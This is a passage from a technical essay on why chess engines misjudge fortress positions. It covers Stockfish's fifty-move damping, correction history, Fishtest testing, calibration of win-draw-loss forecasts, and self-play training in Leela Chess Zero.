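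This tendency supports the reasoning behind the test, but it doesn't show how often the test would mistake a won position for a fortress. The average value of 1,000 won positions can rise steadily even if 100 of them stay flat. The boundary of the group is also approximate because, as the paper notes, chess literature has no strict definition of a "decisive advantage".

The 2017 paper also concludes that values from different depths are not directly comparable. If one winning move scores +3.0 after 10 plies and another scores +3.4 after 20, the difference may come from the extra depth alone. A move into a fortress may score +6.7 at both depths. An engine that compares only the latest scores will pick the fortress, although only the other moves' values are rising.

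The paper also includes a problem in which White must build a fortress to avoid losing. White gives up a bishop, advances four pawns in turn with check, lets the black king capture a piece on d8, and closes the wall with a quiet pawn move. An engine that evaluates the final position incorrectly would avoid this line.

Newer versions of Stockfish still change their scores considerably with depth in ordinary positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) tracked the most extreme scores that Stockfish 17.1, which uses NNUE, gave to starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. The highest scores had dropped to about +1.16 by 15 plies, and the maximum was +0.81 by 30. None of the three highest-scoring positions at 10 plies was still in the top three at 20 or beyond. The study concluded that the large advantages at 10 plies were mostly artifacts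 of shallow search. A score that stays at +5 from 10 to 30 plies would be unusual by comparison, but the study did not test for fortresses. The correct results of these starting positions are also unknown, and an advantage of +0.81 is far from a clear win.

The test also requires a score that can keep rising as a win approaches. A traditional score in pawns can climb from +5 to +10 and beyond. A value network may already give a won position an expected score of 0.99, so its profile will be nearly flat whether or not the attacker is making progress. Such a program would need another measure of progress, such as the predicted number of moves left in the game.

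Tablebases could supply the missing false-alarm rate. They contain vast numbers of positions in which one side is a rook or a bishop ahead, and they give the exact result of each. An engine could search a sample of the wins and a sample of the draws to the same depths, without consulting the tablebase. The share of flat profiles in each group would show how well the test separates wins from draws. However, complete tablebases only cover positions with at most seven pieces, and Nakamura's kind of blockade needs many more.

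## Stockfish: patches to the evaluation and the search, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, Stockfish's developers added several small patches that lower the score when the game is not progressing, or make the engine check that score more carefully. Guid and Bratko had looked for fortresses by watching an engine's scores, without changing the engine itself. None of the patches proves that a position is a draw, which is closer to the aim of Crystal, a separate version of Stockfish. Each patch also had to pass Fishtest, the project's testing system, which measures game results rather than the accuracy of scores.

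### How Fishtest accepts a patch

Fishtest runs on computers that volunteers lend to the project. The patched version plays the current version, usually with about ten seconds a side and then, if it passes, with about a minute a side. If the patched version wins W of N games and loses L, its average score is s = 1/2 + (W − L)/2N, and its gain in Elo is

$$400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}\;\approx\;347\cdot\frac{W-L}{N}.$$

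Most gains are so small that detecting them takes tens of thousands of games. Fishtest uses the results so far to decide when to stop a test. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch is worth −0.5 Elo and that it is worth +1.5 Elo, by tracking the ratio of the results' probability under the second to their probability under the first. The patch passes if the natural logarithm of this ratio reaches 2.94, which means the results are 19 times as probable under the second hypothesis, and fails if it reaches −2.94. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5 percent.

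A patch meant to make Stockfish stronger must pass a test for a gain in strength. A patch that simplifies the code or fixes a fault only has to pass a non-regression test, which checks that it does no harm. In recent tests for a gain, the two hypothesised changes in strength are 0 and 2 normalised Elo in short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 in long ones. For non-regression they are −1.75 and 0.25. A point of normalised Elo is worth about half an ordinary Elo point when Stockfish plays itself.

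### Damping the score while the pieces shuffle

If an engine has shuffled for 40 moves, its advantage is probably not leading anywhere, even if every position along the way scores +5. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, used this clue by making the endgame part of the score shrink as the half-move clock rose, and named fortresses among the endgames it affected. (Titles of this form come from Next Chess Move, a website that publishes builds of Stockfish together with the developer's note on each patch.)

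Stockfish's hand-written evaluation gave every position a middlegame score and an endgame score, then mixed them according to how many pieces were left. By 2020 the rule for shuffling acted on a term called initiative, which affected almost only the endgame score, so the rule did little in a fortress with queens and rooks on the board. It could even increase an advantage it was meant to reduce. For example, a position that scores +1.00 for the middlegame and −1.00 for the endgame totals +0.40 if the mix is 70 percent middlegame. If shuffling pulls the endgame score up to zero, the total rises to +0.70.

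*Dev Builds » 20200610-1107* (Nicolet, 2020) replaced this rule in June 2020 with one that damps the whole score directly. By the formula above, the patch gained 2.0 Elo in 43,072 short games and 2.5 Elo in 37,376 long ones. The margin of error in the short games was about ±2 Elo, so neither figure is precise.

The early formula took the score to zero in a straight line as the clock approached 100. A later patch tuned it, and by late 2025 the rule was

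$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot k}{212},$$

where v is the score and k is the half-move clock. With the clock at 90, a score of +5.00 becomes 5.00 − 5.00 × 90/212, or about +2.88. At 100 it would still be +2.64, although a player could then claim a draw.

syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, gave several reasons for stopping at about half. One was that an engine should not throw away its whole advantage to avoid a draw. With the clock at 90, the late-2025 rule makes a pawn move or a capture attractive if the position afterwards scores more than +2.88, while the older rule would have settled for anything above +0.50. Another participant asked what was wrong with giving up a knight for a pawn if the alternative was a draw. syzygy then admitted that the argument didn't quite work, because the engine will give up the material anyway once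 its search sees the draw. Perhaps the real danger was that an engine that was slowly improving its position would act too hastily, or that a steeper formula would disturb ordinary play.

Christopher Whittington, who posts as chrisw, objected that the formula is plainly wrong at 100, where the true value of the position is zero. He suspected that the tuning had helped by reducing the damping at low counts, and had spoiled the end of the line as a side effect. He suggested a curve that falls slowly at first and quickly near the limit. Applied to a score of +5.00, with straight lines between the points he named, the proposals look like this:

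| Half-move clock | Straight to zero | Late-2025 rule | Whittington's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4.00 | +4.53 | +4.92 |
| 60 | +2.00 | +3.58 | +4.75 |
| 90 | +0.50 | +2.88 | +2.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | +2.64 | 0.00 |

syzygy replied that several years of automatic tuning had kept returning to a formula that roughly halves the score, so it was hard to call that choice wrong, at least among straight lines. But syzygy accepted that the result might mostly reflect low counts.

 

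Whittington pointed out that with the clock at 80 or 90, a search reaches the limit and returns 0.0 within milliseconds, so the formula's value near 100 rarely affects a move. Nobody in the discussion tested another curve, and syzygy said the alternatives were speculation until someone had played a million games with them.

Damping changes the result for the wall of sixteen pawns. The static score there now depends on the clock as well as the pieces, so it is no longer the same throughout the region, and the score the search returns falls with depth. Starting with the clock at zero, a 20-ply search ends in positions with the clock at 20 and returns +4.53 instead of +5.00, and a 40-ply search returns +4.06. But if White has a harmless pawn move to spare, the search can put it at the end of the line, where it resets the clock and restores the full +5.00.

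### Asking the slower network

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept its hand-written evaluation, as *introducing nnue evaluation* announced. The hand-written evaluation was faster, so the engine came to use it whenever a rough material count suggested that one side was winning comfortably, and used the network for closer positions. This saved time in most games, but it meant that the engine used the less accurate evaluation for fortresses with a large material advantage.

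According to Next Chess Move, *Use NNUE more for fortresses* made the material threshold rise with the half-move clock. The longer a line went without a capture or a pawn move, the larger the advantage had to be before Stockfish used the hand-written score. Stockfish could then use the network to double-check possible fortresses without slowing down the rest of the search. The patch gained 1.2 Elo in 51,824 short games and 1.8 Elo in 29,768 long ones.

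A related patch, Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, made the threshold rise faster so that the engine would spend less time on lines leading to fortresses. Its developer wrote that the hand-written evaluation is "just bad" in some of these positions.

A second evaluation helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The early networks learned from scores that a search had produced, so they could have inherited some of the same errors about fortresses. The gains suggest that the network was at least somewhat better in the positions the patch sent to it, but the tests measured wins and losses, and most of the games probably had no fortress. The switch became unnecessary when the developers removed the hand-written evaluation.

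### Correction history

Correction history lets Stockfish adjust its static evaluation during a game. The idea came from another engine, Caissa. Viz, who wrote the Stockfish version, explains in *@Discord guys* (2024) that the engine records how far its search results differ from its static evaluations for each pawn structure and stores these differences in a table. When it meets the same structure again, it uses them to shift the static evaluation. There are too many pawn structures to give each its own entry, so the table identifies them by a short numerical code, and different structures sometimes share an entry.

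The original patch left out positions in which the best move was a capture, and gave more weight to results from deeper searches. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* also records that the adjustment was limited to 32 internal units, the whole numbers in which Stockfish calculates. Stockfish has tied its displayed scores to the likelihood of winning since version 15.1, and in the 2025 code +1.00 is roughly 356 internal units. On that conversion, the patch could change a score by at most 0.09. The patch gained 1.2 Elo in 128,672 short games and 1.6 Elo in 97,422 long ones.

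In a 2025 version of the Stockfish search code, the update begins with the difference between the search result V and the static evaluation E, after a search of depth d:

$$b=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{d\,(V-E)}{8},\,-256,\,256\right).$$

Here "clip" means that any value outside the limits moves to the nearer limit. The engine multiplies b by a weight w, which differs from table to table, and changes the stored entry e to

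$$e' = e + wb - \frac{e\,|wb|}{1024}.$$

The last term keeps the entry between −1024 and 1024, because each update has less effect as the entry approaches the limit.

In a fortress where the search returns the same wrong value as the static evaluation, V − E is zero, so b is also zero and the entry does not change. Correction history relies on differences between search and evaluation and therefore cannot detect an error that both share.

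The missing disagreement comes from lines that end in a repetition or at the fifty-move limit, which the search scores as draws. (The code returns plus or minus one internal unit instead of exactly zero, to avoid "3-fold blindness", a phrase from a code comment. In *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?*, konsolas (2019) asked other programmers to explain the phrase.) The attacker can usually avoid repeating a position for a long time, as in the wall. The fifty-move limit is harder to avoid, but a 30-ply search will normally reach it only when the clock is at about 70.

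Suppose the clock is at 90 and the attacker has no useful pawn move. The static evaluation is +2.88, or about 1,024 units, and a 10-ply search returns zero. The difference multiplied by 10/8 is −1,280, which the code clips to −256. For the pawn table, w is 111/128, so the entry moves from zero to −222. A second update takes it to −396, and ten updates take it to about −935, close to its limit. Stockfish normally clears these tables only before a new game, so the correction remains available on later moves.

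Damping also creates some disagreement before the search reaches a rule draw. With an undamped score of +5.00, a 10-ply search ends in positions whose clocks are ten plies further on and whose scores are about 84 units lower. The update then moves the pawn entry about 9 percent of the way to its limit. By this arithmetic, long aimless play could steadily push the correction down if the attacker has no pawn move that resets the clock. The code does not show how often this happens in practice.

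A pawn move creates a new pawn structure, which usually has a different entry in the table. When it does, the correction learned for the old structure no longer applies, just when the attacker has restarted the fifty-move count, as Rybka did against Nakamura. Later versions also use tables whose entries still apply after a pawn move. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543*, added one indexed by material, again following Caissa. Eight days later, Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, added tables for major pieces, minor pieces and all pieces other than pawns, an idea from the engine Sirius. The 2025 code uses tables for pawns, minor pieces, each side's pieces other than pawns, and pairs of moves.

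These tables allow a much larger correction than the original patch did. A 2026 copy of the Stockfish code limits each entry to 1024. If every table reaches that limit, the 2025 weights give a total correction of 312 units, or about 0.88, which could lower a false +5.00 to about +4.12. After a pawn move that leads to an empty pawn entry, the other tables could still lower the false score to about +4.29, but both corrected scores look like easy wins.

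The correction also makes Stockfish search more carefully. When the tables show a large error in either direction, the code searches later moves more deeply, by about 1.3 plies at the maximum correction, and is slower to discard a line because of its static score. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, introduced the second change, which gained about 0.7 Elo in 545,504 short games. The more careful search may matter more in a fortress than the shift in the score, because a deeper search is more likely to reach a draw by rule.

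Developers have kept refining the method. FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, updated corrections differently for scores that were too high and scores that were too low, and gained about 1.1 Elo at each time control. A patch described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) let processor threads share their corrections. In the discussion with Viz, Connor McMonigle, who writes the engine Seer, described a version that groups positions by the network's internal representation of them instead of by pawn structure. This version could in principle apply a correction from one fortress to a similar one with a different pawn structure, though McMonigle did not present it as a fix for fortresses.

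### Stored scores and searches that get stuck

The search can also miss a draw by rule because Stockfish reuses stored results. If the table of searched positions ignores the half-move clock, a score of +5 from early in the shuffling can replace a search that would have found the fifty-move draw. joergoster (2020, *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848*) wrote a patch in January 2020 after Stockfish blundered a tournament game this way. Storing the clock with each position would prevent the error, but it lowers Elo in general because the engine can reuse far fewer results. As a compromise, later versions keep separate results for each step of eight plies from a count of 14 upwards, so a score from early in the shuffling no longer replaces one near the limit. Stockfish can still confuse counts within the same step. As a "partial workaround", in the words of a code comment, the 2025 version no longer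 ends the search of a position early because of a stored score once the clock reaches 90.

Some searches instead stopped making visible progress. In the Lichess discussion *How deep can you analyse this FEN code?*, a user reported that Stockfish 16 reached depth 62 in one position on the first attempt, but stayed at depth 24 for minutes on the second while still examining 2.3 million positions a second. Another participant noted that the line ended in a fifty-move draw.

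Search extensions can cause this kind of trouble. Stockfish looks further along a line when one move seems much better than the alternatives. In the 2025 code, a move can add up to three plies to the remaining depth, while playing it uses up one. A long series of extensions could keep a line going almost indefinitely, so the code stops extending a line once it is twice as long as the nominal search depth. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to keep the search from getting stuck.

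That limit was evidently not enough. pb00067 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058*, fixed the reported fault in November, choosing the simplest of several versions that had passed testing. The fix was accepted as a non-regression patch, with measured gains of 0.3 Elo in 126,368 short games and 0.4 Elo in 114,786 long ones. By December the search code contained a test named isShuffling. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251221-1443*, removed one of its terms, which had no effect.

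### What Fishtest rewards

Among the patches above that had to show a gain, Monroe's measured 0.7 Elo and the others between about 1 and 2.5. Their real value is probably lower, because a test stops when the results look good enough, and that is more likely to happen during a lucky run. Viz recalls that about 100 successful patches separated Stockfish 10 from Stockfish 11 and gained about 50 Elo in total, or an average of half a point each.

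The individual Elo figures are uncertain, as a small change to the damping formula shows. MinetaS (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240601-1809*, simplified the formula by removing a constant, and the new version measured 2.2 Elo stronger in short games and 1.8 Elo stronger in long ones. Taken literally, these results mean that removing the constant gained about as much Elo as introducing damping did.

Rare errors are difficult to fix under this system. Suppose a patch saves half a point in one game out of 1,000 by recognising a fortress. It raises the average score by 0.0005, which is about 0.35 Elo, or 0.7 in normalised Elo. If x is the true gain and the test compares the values x₀ and x₁, the chance of passing is approximately

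$$P=\frac{1}{1+19^{h}},\qquad h=\frac{x_0+x_1-2x}{x_1-x_0}.$$

The patch has a 29 percent chance of passing in short games and a 9 percent chance in long ones, so it has about a 3 percent chance of passing both. If it were already in Stockfish and someone proposed deleting it as a simplification, the deletion would have about a 54 percent chance of passing each non-regression test, or 29 percent for both. A useful fortress rule is therefore about ten times as likely to be removed, once someone tries, as it was to be accepted.

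Stockfish did remove a rule of this kind, though for a better reason. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190502-1722*, added an extension for shuffling lines, and the patch passed its test in games at a very long time control. Six months later MichaelB7 (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191104-2301*, removed it. An earlier patch note had listed four drawn positions that needed the rule, and MichaelB7 found that Stockfish could by then solve all four without it. In one, White has a rook against a bishop and all sixteen pawns are locked. The removal also passed three non-regression tests. Four positions are a small sample, but checking them gave information about fortresses that the test games alone could not.

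As a basic check on a patch, Stockfish searches a fixed list of positions and counts how many positions it visits during the search. If the patch leaves the count unchanged, it appears to have no effect. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191017-1303*, noticed that the list had no position with a high half-move clock, which results from shuffling, so most patches that depended on one appeared to do nothing. He added such a position from a recent tournament game.

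Self-play may also hide fortress errors. If both versions wrongly evaluate a fortress as lost for the defender, neither will aim for it when losing, so the attacker never loses half a point by allowing it. A patch that corrects the evaluation gains half a point when the patched version reaches the fortress and draws, but only if the position comes up often enough will this affect the total score.

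Giving rare errors little weight is reasonable for an engine built to win games. It is less suitable for someone analysing a blocked endgame with Stockfish, who cares more about that position than about the average over 100,000 games. The fix for stuck searches only had to be harmless to pass Fishtest, and a fortress patch could be accepted the same way if the developers agreed to treat the false score as a fault.

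### Stockfish 18 and 19

According to the January 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18, correction history and other search refinements enabled the engine to "evaluate fortresses significantly better than previous versions". The announcement included no figures for fortresses. Its reported gain of up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17 covers all kinds of positions, so it cannot confirm the claim. A direct test would compare both versions' scores for the same drawn fortresses and for won positions with similar material. The won positions are needed because an engine could improve on fortresses simply by lowering every large score.

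The limits in the 2025 code make it unlikely that the correction itself turns a +5 into a draw score. If Stockfish 18 does much better, more of the improvement probably comes from searching doubtful positions further, or from its new network. That network takes as input which pieces are under threat, and it was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero.

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18. Its announcement does not mention fortresses, but two of the changes could affect them. The network has new inputs for pairs of pawns, which might help it recognise a locked pawn wall. The developers also removed a second, smaller network, which they said had underperformed in some positions. Stockfish had used it since version 16.1 to save time when one side was far ahead in material. Fortresses with a false winning score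 often have this kind of material imbalance, so the full network now evaluates cases that the smaller one used to handle.

For Stockfish 19, the developers also rescored all the training positions with a strong Leela network, so Stockfish's scores for fortresses now depend heavily on Leela's. Where Leela correctly scores a fortress as a draw, Stockfish can learn to score it near zero before the fifty-move rule takes effect, if its much smaller network can distinguish the fortress from similar won positions.

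## Stockfish's win probabilities: accurate on average, wrong in fortresses

Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, Stockfish has tied its displayed score to the chance of winning, so a false +5.00 in a fortress amounts to predicting an almost certain win in a drawn position. The developers fit the formula behind this prediction, the win-draw-loss model, to millions of games. Fortresses are so rare in those games that the formula can match the games closely and still be wrong in almost every fortress.

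### From a score to three probabilities

On the older scale in pawns, the win probability for a given score kept changing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) lists the score at which Stockfish had a 50 percent chance of beating itself: 1.13 pawns in June 2020, 1.34 in April 2022 and 1.67 in July 2022. VandeVondele's patch fixed that score at +1.00. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the 50 percent applies against an equally strong opponent with one minute per side and 0.6 seconds added per move, and the probability would differ under other conditions.

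The current formula uses the internal score *v* and a material count *M*. As *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains, *M* adds up both sides' pieces, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so a full board counts 78. The latest fit appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). With x = M/58,

$$a = -142.7x^3+372.4x^2-340.7x+415.2,\qquad b = 5.9x^3+15.6x^2-30.6x+69.6,$$

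$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a-v)/b}},\qquad P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a+v)/b}},$$

and the rest is the probability of a draw. Here *a* is the internal score at which the chance of winning is 50 percent, and *b* controls how quickly the chance changes around that point. Stockfish displays *v* divided by *a*. When 58 points of material remain, for example after a trade of queens and one pawn each, *a* is 304 and *b* is 61, which gives these probabilities:

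| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The developers refit the formula as the engine changes, which affects the evaluation Stockfish displays but not the moves it plays. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) records that the value of *a* at 58 points rose from 377 to 385 in January 2026. It fell to 304 in September, so Stockfish now shows +1.00 where it would have shown about +0.78 before.

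The wall of sixteen pawns has a material count of 21, so *a* is about 334 and *b* about 61. If Stockfish displayed +5.00 there, the formula would put the chance that White fails to win at less than one in three billion. With the half-move clock at 90, damping would reduce the score to +2.88, which still means a chance of winning above 99.99 percent.

### The games behind the model

The September fit used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games played on Fishtest from a book of unbalanced openings. About half of the positions came from drawn games. According to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, the developers use only long games played on a single processor thread between versions of nearly equal strength. They also leave out positions with a material count below 17, because including them made the fit less accurate elsewhere. This excludes the corner fortress, which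 has a material count of 4.

Stockfish's *WDL model* describes a program that reduces each position to the result of the game, the move number, the material count and the score. The data don't include the pawn structure, so a fortress gets the same forecast as every other position with the same score and material.

A participant in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a TalkChess discussion that began in 2020, described such a probability as the frequency of a result among positions that share certain characteristics in a certain collection of games. It therefore depends on which characteristics and games are chosen. At the time, the model used the score and the number of plies played. The participants kinderchocolate, Alayan and Pio (2020) debated this choice of characteristics, and Pio guessed that shuffling and the remaining material would predict results better.

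The developers later replaced the move number with material in the win-probability formula, but did not add shuffling as an input. This may have made the forecasts slightly worse for fortresses. Alayan had noted that, for a given score, the old formula made a draw more likely as the game went on. Shuffling adds moves but leaves the material unchanged, so while it continues, only a lower score can now reduce the predicted chance of a win.

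The recorded results can also be wrong. To save time, Fishtest ended games early and awarded wins based only on the engines' evaluations. In 2020, Alayan described the threshold as a four-pawn advantage held for a few plies, and pointed out that some of these games would have ended in draws. If both copies of Stockfish evaluate a fortress at +5, this rule records a win, and the false forecast looks correct.

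In *adjudication of games before they are finished*, Blass suggested playing the first 1,000 games of each match to the end and counting how many results the adjudication rule would have changed. The same method could be used to check the win probabilities, with extra games from positions with a high score and a high half-move clock.

### A small group with a large error

Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that positions with an 80 percent forecast lead to wins 80 percent of the time. The usual test sorts the forecasts into bins with similar probabilities. Suppose bin *k* holds n_k of the *n* positions, with an average forecast of p_k and an actual share of wins y_k. The expected calibration error is then

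$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert y_k-p_k\rvert .$$

The following numbers are invented. They describe one bin of 1,000 positions, all with a 99 percent forecast, of which two are fortresses.

| Group | Positions | Wins | Share won | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortresses | 2 | 0 | 0% | 99 |
| Other positions | 998 | 988 | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Whole bin | 1,000 | 988 | 98.8% | 0.2 |

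If this bin held a fifth of all positions and the other bins had no error, the expected calibration error would be 0.0004. It would be zero if 990 of the bin's other 998 positions were wins, because exactly 99 percent of the bin would then be wins. The forecast for the two fortresses would still be 99 points too high.

A sample of 1,000 positions would not reveal the problem, because chance typically shifts the share of wins by about 0.3 percentage points. Millions of games could reveal a gap of 0.2 points, but the obvious correction would be to lower every forecast in the bin slightly. The fit may also be weaker at the extremes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reported that the first version of the model matched the data closely, especially for win rates between 5 and 95 percent. The forecast win rate for a fortress scored at +5 is above that range.

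Splitting the data can reveal errors that cancel out in an average. *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship*, a study of Stockfish from before version 15.1, compared scores with game results in 15.6 million positions. When Stockfish scored its own position at +2.00, it averaged 0.80 points per game. When it scored its position at −2.00, its opponent averaged 0.87. A single curve fitted to both cases would be off by about 0.04 points in each. The study first attributed this asymmetry to an evaluation term called optimism, but some asymmetry remained without that term.

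### Calibration within groups

The two signs are easy to check separately because anyone can tell them apart. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to large collections of overlapping groups in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and called it multicalibration. They were concerned with fairness in cases such as lending, where a lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. That forecast is calibrated for the community as a whole but much too low for the members who are likely to repay.

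Let *S* be a group and S_v the members of *S* with forecast *v*. If p*_i is the true probability for member *i*, the forecasts are calibrated on *S* to within α when, apart from small exceptions,

$$\Bigl|\,v-\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S_v}[\,p^*_i\,]\Bigr|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } v.$$

They are multicalibrated for a collection of groups if this holds for every group in the collection. For example, if one group contains all positions with sixteen blocked pawns and α is 0.05, the positions in that group with a 99 percent forecast must have an average true chance of winning of at least 94 percent. The guarantee still applies only to averages, so if half the blocked positions were wins and half were fortresses, a forecast of 50 percent for all of them would satisfy it.

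The collection cannot contain every possible group, because the forecasts would then have to be essentially perfect. Someone could wait until the games ended and pick out the 12 positions in the invented bin that were not won. That group would contain no wins, although ten of its positions were ordinary ones in which the stronger side failed to win. Hébert-Johnson and Kim therefore allow only groups that a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, can identify from the data available beforehand. The set of all fortresses does not automatically qualify, because whether a position is a fortress depends on the result of correct play. Someone has to supply a rule that recognises at least some fortresses from the data available beforehand.

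The engine programmer Jörg Oster wrote a rule for detecting fortresses for a private version of Stockfish. *The problem with adjudication based on score* (Banks, Oster and colleagues, 2019) shows that the rule applies when all sixteen pawns are on the board, each is directly blocked by an enemy pawn, and every piece is behind its own side's pawns. In a test position with two extra rooks for Black, the other terms of the evaluation put Black about ten pawns ahead, and the rule brought the total close to zero. The rule would also apply to the wall of sixteen pawns, but not to the corner fortress or to any wall with a pawn missing. It does not check whether a sacrifice could break through.

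Once a rule picks out the group, very little data is enough to show the error. If the 99 percent forecasts were right and the games independent, two draws in two games would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Finding the rule is much harder. Hébert-Johnson and Kim's algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a forecast value where the forecasts are wrong on average, shifts those forecasts, and stops when no such group remains. The number of examples it may need grows as 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data, so making that group 1,000 times rarer multiplies the number by about 32,000. For large collections of groups, they proved that the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts the labels slightly better than chance even when no available rule fits them well. No efficient general method for this is known.

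Practical methods have mostly used short lists of groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the experiments with one leading method, PMCBoost, combined at most three attributes into about 14 to 28 groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply features instead. The program trains decision trees on those features and the original forecast to find regions where the forecast is off, and repeats this until the error on separate data stops falling. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. For chess, the features could include the half-move clock and the number of blocked pawns, but the trees could not find a distinction the features do not express, such as whether a king can get through.

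One of MCGrad's safeguards against fitting noise would also make fortresses hard to correct. A tree can split off a region only if the sum of *f*(1 − *f*) over the region's examples is large enough, where *f* is the current forecast. The program therefore needs more examples to correct a region separately when its forecasts there are more confident. If the minimum sum were 20, for example, a region would need 80 examples at a forecast of 50 percent, about 2,000 at 99 percent and about 200,000 at 99.99 percent.

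A calibration measure weighted by group size can stay small even when a small group is badly miscalibrated. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the largest calibration error within any group. In the invented bin, the two fortresses add only 0.002 to a size-weighted measure, but the error within their group is 0.99. In experiments on two public datasets, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that group-based measures usually showed significantly more miscalibration than a measure for the whole population. It also found that the group-based measures were mostly noise unless adjusted for the uncertainty in each group.

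### Choosing the positions where the forecast fails

A calibration test samples positions as they occur in a set of games, whereas an engine chooses the lines it scores highest. Suppose an engine can choose among ten lines, each with a 0.2 percent chance of ending in a fortress. If a fortress always scores higher than the alternatives, the engine picks one whenever one is available. The chance of that is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2 percent, which is about ten times the rate for a single line. With 30 lines it is nearly 6 percent.

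This effect depends on the false scores being higher than the sound ones. If fortresses scored no higher than other positions, choosing the highest score would lead to one only 0.2 percent of the time. The lines in a real search also resemble each other, so the chance of choosing a fortress does not keep multiplying with every line examined. A defender with the same false evaluation will also avoid the fortress, as happens in self-play.

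A defender who recognises fortresses will aim for them instead, as Nakamura did against Rybka. If fortresses make up a share *r* of the positions with a given forecast, and steering multiplies the odds of reaching one by *w*, their new share is

$$r'=\frac{wr}{wr+1-r}.$$

With the invented values *r* = 0.002 and *w* = 100, fortresses make up about 17 percent of the positions with a 99 percent forecast. If the forecast comes true 99 percent of the time in the other positions, it comes true about 82 percent of the time overall. A calibration test on Fishtest games would not show this drop, because neither side in those games steers towards fortresses. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo similarly steer it into positions it misjudges.

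### When the errors cost little Elo

Oster never proposed the blockade rule for the official Stockfish, because it "only fixes a corner-case without any measurable benefit". Another participant in the same discussion defended ending test games based on the engine's score, even if 1 percent of the results were wrong, because it makes testing much faster. Both arguments are reasonable for measuring strength, because losing half a point in one game out of 1,000 lowers a rating by only about 0.35 Elo.

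A third participant went further and argued that an engine that evaluates a drawn position as lost should lose the game and the rating points, which it will gain back when its evaluation improves. This is a fair way to rate an engine, but it gives the win-draw-loss model a bad example, because the model then counts a drawn position as won.

The Elo argument also depends on such losses being as rare elsewhere as in the test games. If an opponent could cause them in one game out of ten, Stockfish would lose about 35 Elo, most of what Stockfish 19 gained over its predecessor.

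## Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero: networks trained by self-play

Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero learn to evaluate positions from the results of their own games, so they don't learn false scores from another engine. If a fortress comes up in self-play and the defender holds it, every position from that game is labelled a draw in the training data. With enough games, the network should learn to recognise fortresses without a hand-written rule.

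*Achilles heel of Chess engines*, an October 2018 post on Leela Chess Zero's website, called fortresses the biggest weakness of chess engines. It said traditional engines had no hope of solving them until they could search 80 plies or more. It described neural networks as more promising because they learn from the games they see, but reported that Leela was so far no better in fortresses and perhaps shuffled even more than other engines.

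The post first describes this as puzzling, because the original form of MCTS plays random games to the end, and a fortress that holds to the end is a draw. Its explanation is that Leela plays no random games and relies on the network alone. Random games would probably not have helped much, since the defender also moves at random and soon breaks the fortress.

In most of the post's test positions, the engine has to give up material to build a fortress, and the timing can matter. In one, White draws by giving up a bishop for a pawn, but loses if the bishop moves to f4 first, because the sacrifice then comes one move too late. The network has to give these two very similar positions different values.

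### Finding the move and valuing the position

In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of Leela's networks on a collection of fortresses, which he also altered by adding or removing pieces. *Diversifying AI* reports that even the best network did not solve all of them after a million simulations.

Altered positions are a useful test because a small change can reverse the result. *Diversifying AI* includes a drawn position where Black is ahead by three bishops and a knight. Removing Black's bishop on e6 makes the position a win for White, while removing the one on c8 makes it a win for Black, because the black king can then get out of the corner. A network that mainly counts material would misjudge at least one of these positions.

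In many of Steingrimsson's test positions, Leela missed the right move because its search had not explored that move enough. In others it found the move but still misjudged the position.

The first failure comes from the way the program divides up its simulations. AlphaZero's search picks the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

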